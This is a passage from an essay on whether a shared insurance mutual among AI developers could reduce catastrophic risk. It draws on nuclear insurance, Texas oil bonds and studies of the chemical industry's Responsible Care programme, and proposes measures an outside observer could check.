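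Trout also argues that insurers estimate rare disasters well when they know they are covering them. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers had little data but put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had estimated 1 in 20,000. But to reward care, an insurer has to tell safer plants from riskier ones, and it can be right about the average reactor without being able to do that.

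A single developers' mutual would have no competitor offering A easier inspections, but its members might all prefer easy ones.

### When cover can lower harm despite moral hazard

Trout argues more broadly, in reply to the sceptics, that insurance can reduce harm only if something already makes firms too careless and the insurer is better placed to correct it. The simplest case is a judgment-proof firm. If the members pay for losses through calls, a developer worth $3 billion would owe $3.6 billion after its own $10 billion accident, so it would lose everything whether or not it had joined. Joining therefore does not weaken its motive for care, and if inspectors cut its yearly risk from 3 percent to 2 percent, no added carelessness offsets that reduction.

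Trout cites good evidence from oil and gas, a 2019 study by Judson Boomhower of what happened when Texas made producers post bonds against environmental damage. About 6 percent of producers, mostly small ones, left the market, and environmental outcomes improved. The largest producers did not change their output. A compulsory scheme for AI might likewise restrain the richest developers much less than those that could not pay for their accidents.

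Overconfidence is another possible cause of carelessness. Trout suggests that the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. An outside insurer with its own money at stake need not share the company's optimism. A mutual is only partly independent of that optimism, because the optimists own it. Trout replies that no single policyholder controls a mutual's board. That should help against one reckless member, but not against a mistaken belief that all five members share.

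### Responsible Care: a common code without shared losses

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the chemical industry fell during the 1980s, and polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt it, but companies set their own targets, graded their own progress and did not pay for each other's accidents. A board member said the association relied on gentle persuasion, with no threat of force behind it.

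King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. Since 1987 American manufacturers had been required to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belonged to the association. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 were members by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

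Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The second result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the study. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that membership slowed improvement, but they found no evidence that it helped. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other firms. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have reported a large reduction while improving more slowly than the rest of the industry.

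Later research found that the programme's effect depended on the type of harm. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar non-member plants. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69 percent, or about three a year per 100 plants. A different method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

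One possible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, a common code may work best when members already have a strong reason to protect themselves. Like pollution, an AI catastrophe might leave the developer's own property untouched.

In 2005 the association introduced compulsory certification by outside auditors and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing safety goals, but not whether its emissions met any particular limit. The published version of the study (2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018),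 in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed small improvements.

King has become more hopeful about the programme. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King describes how the industry responded to the 2000 study by adding outside checks and a way to discipline members. King also cites newer research that found members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. That research appeared in 2005, the year certification became compulsory, so it is weak evidence about what certification achieved.

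Responsible Care suggests that a common code, a shared reputation and even outside auditors may change little if nobody penalises poor results. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could have the same problem. We can't tell from the programme whether sharing losses would have solved it, because no similar group of chemical companies tried that. King and Lenox attribute the nuclear operators' greater success mainly to enforceable sanctions, backed by a government regulator.

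An observer could separate the two effects better by comparing different risks at the same companies. Suppose one code covers both financial fraud and attacks on power grids, but the mutual pays only for the attacks. If members' safeguards against attacks then improve faster than those against fraud, shared losses may be the reason. But developers might worry more about power grids anyway, so the observer would need to know how quickly both kinds of safeguard were improving before the mutual began.

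### Why five quiet years prove little

Whether a mutual's members have catastrophes is a poor test of whether it reduces harm. The table shows the chance that all five members avoid a $10 billion accident, assuming their risks are independent.

| Each member's yearly chance of an accident | No accident in five years | No accident in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 78 percent | 61 percent |
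| 2 percent | 60 percent | 36 percent |
| 4 percent | 36 percent | 13 percent |

If five members each have an independent 2 percent risk of an accident per year, they have a 60 percent chance of getting through five years without one, even if the mutual does nothing to make them safer. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the mutual has cut each member's annual risk to 1 percent or left it at 2 percent. Five years without an accident should raise the observer's confidence that the mutual works from 50 percent to only 56 percent. If all the risk came from a single flaw shared by the five developers, confidence should rise to only 51 percent.

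One accident would not prove that the mutual had failed, either. If at least one occurred within five years, the observer in the independent case should still see a 36 percent chance that the mutual had halved the risk. It would take about 30 years without an accident to make a 2 percent risk look implausible by the usual statistical standard, and the models would have changed many times by then.

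### Signs an outsider could check

An observer therefore has to look at what the mutual does between catastrophes, starting with whether A's premium changes when its safety practices change but its size does not. In the earlier example, dropping the tests should add about $80 million. Differences between members' premiums are not enough, since cyber premiums differed too, mostly by revenue and industry. Even if A's premium rises as expected, a later discount might reward A for threatening to leave rather than for restoring the tests. Equal premiums could also be reasonable if the mutual adjusts retentions instead, or can't tell which members are riskier.

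A mutual that has never refused or restricted cover may have very careful members, or it may be afraid to offend them. The chemical association had never expelled a member for breaking its code, and the nuclear inspectorate has never expelled one, yet their records are very different. Smaller restrictions, such as refusing to cover one untested model, are more informative than expulsions, but they can also mislead. A mutual might restrict a newcomer to protect its established members, or exclude an activity because it does not understand the risk. CSIS describes American insurers' retreat from AI as "regulating by withdrawal". An observer needs to know whether the member changed the activity or continued it without cover.

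The speed of repairs is easier to measure but also easy to manipulate. Suppose inspectors report 100 problems, and a member fixes 95 minor ones in ten days each and the five most dangerous in 300 days each. The average is less than 25 days, which hides the long delays on the dangerous problems. The mutual should therefore report serious problems separately and say how long the oldest has been open. Inspectors should also test each repair, because a member can close a finding by writing a new policy that nobody follows. If the mutual judges inspectors by how quickly members make repairs, inspectors may avoid reporting problems that are difficult to fix.

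Incidents should reach the mutual before journalists, customers or outside researchers discover them. An observer can compare members' reports with outsiders' discoveries to estimate how many incidents members are hiding. Suppose members report 60 incidents in a year and outsiders independently discover 20, including 15 of those 60. Members reported three quarters of the incidents that outsiders found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were 80 in total, so the mutual missed 20.

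The true number could be higher, because outsiders tend to find the most visible incidents, which are the hardest for members to hide. A company that hides its failures well might appear to have a perfect reporting record. A rise in reports could mean either more accidents or more honesty. The mutual's lawyers could also make the figures useless by discouraging written reports, as some cyber insurers' lawyers did.

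New standards should require members to do something they were not already doing. The observer could count how many members fail a new standard on the day the mutual adopts it. If none do, the mutual has probably just written down their existing practice. That may still be useful if it stops members from becoming less careful later. A demanding standard is not necessarily a good sign either, because it may add paperwork without making models safer or mainly burden one member's competitors. Standards also need updating. According to Vidovic and colleagues, government rules covered 13 percent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002, so a code that had once gone well beyond the law no longer added much to it.

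The mutual's lobbying is another clue to its priorities. Car insurers' support for airbags is an encouraging precedent because they had a financial interest in fewer injuries. A developers' mutual might support a safety law for the same reason, but it might also want to burden smaller rivals or head off a stricter law. Support for a rule that costs its members money, such as one that gives regulators access to its inspection reports, is more convincing. The mutual's silence on a law is hard to interpret because members can still lobby separately.

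Observers will need comparable information about developers outside the mutual, and about the period before it began. King and Lenox could detect the chemical companies' slow progress because the law required both members and non-members to report emissions, starting two years before Responsible Care began. If AI developers start counting incidents and timing repairs only after they form a mutual, nobody will know whether its members were already improving.
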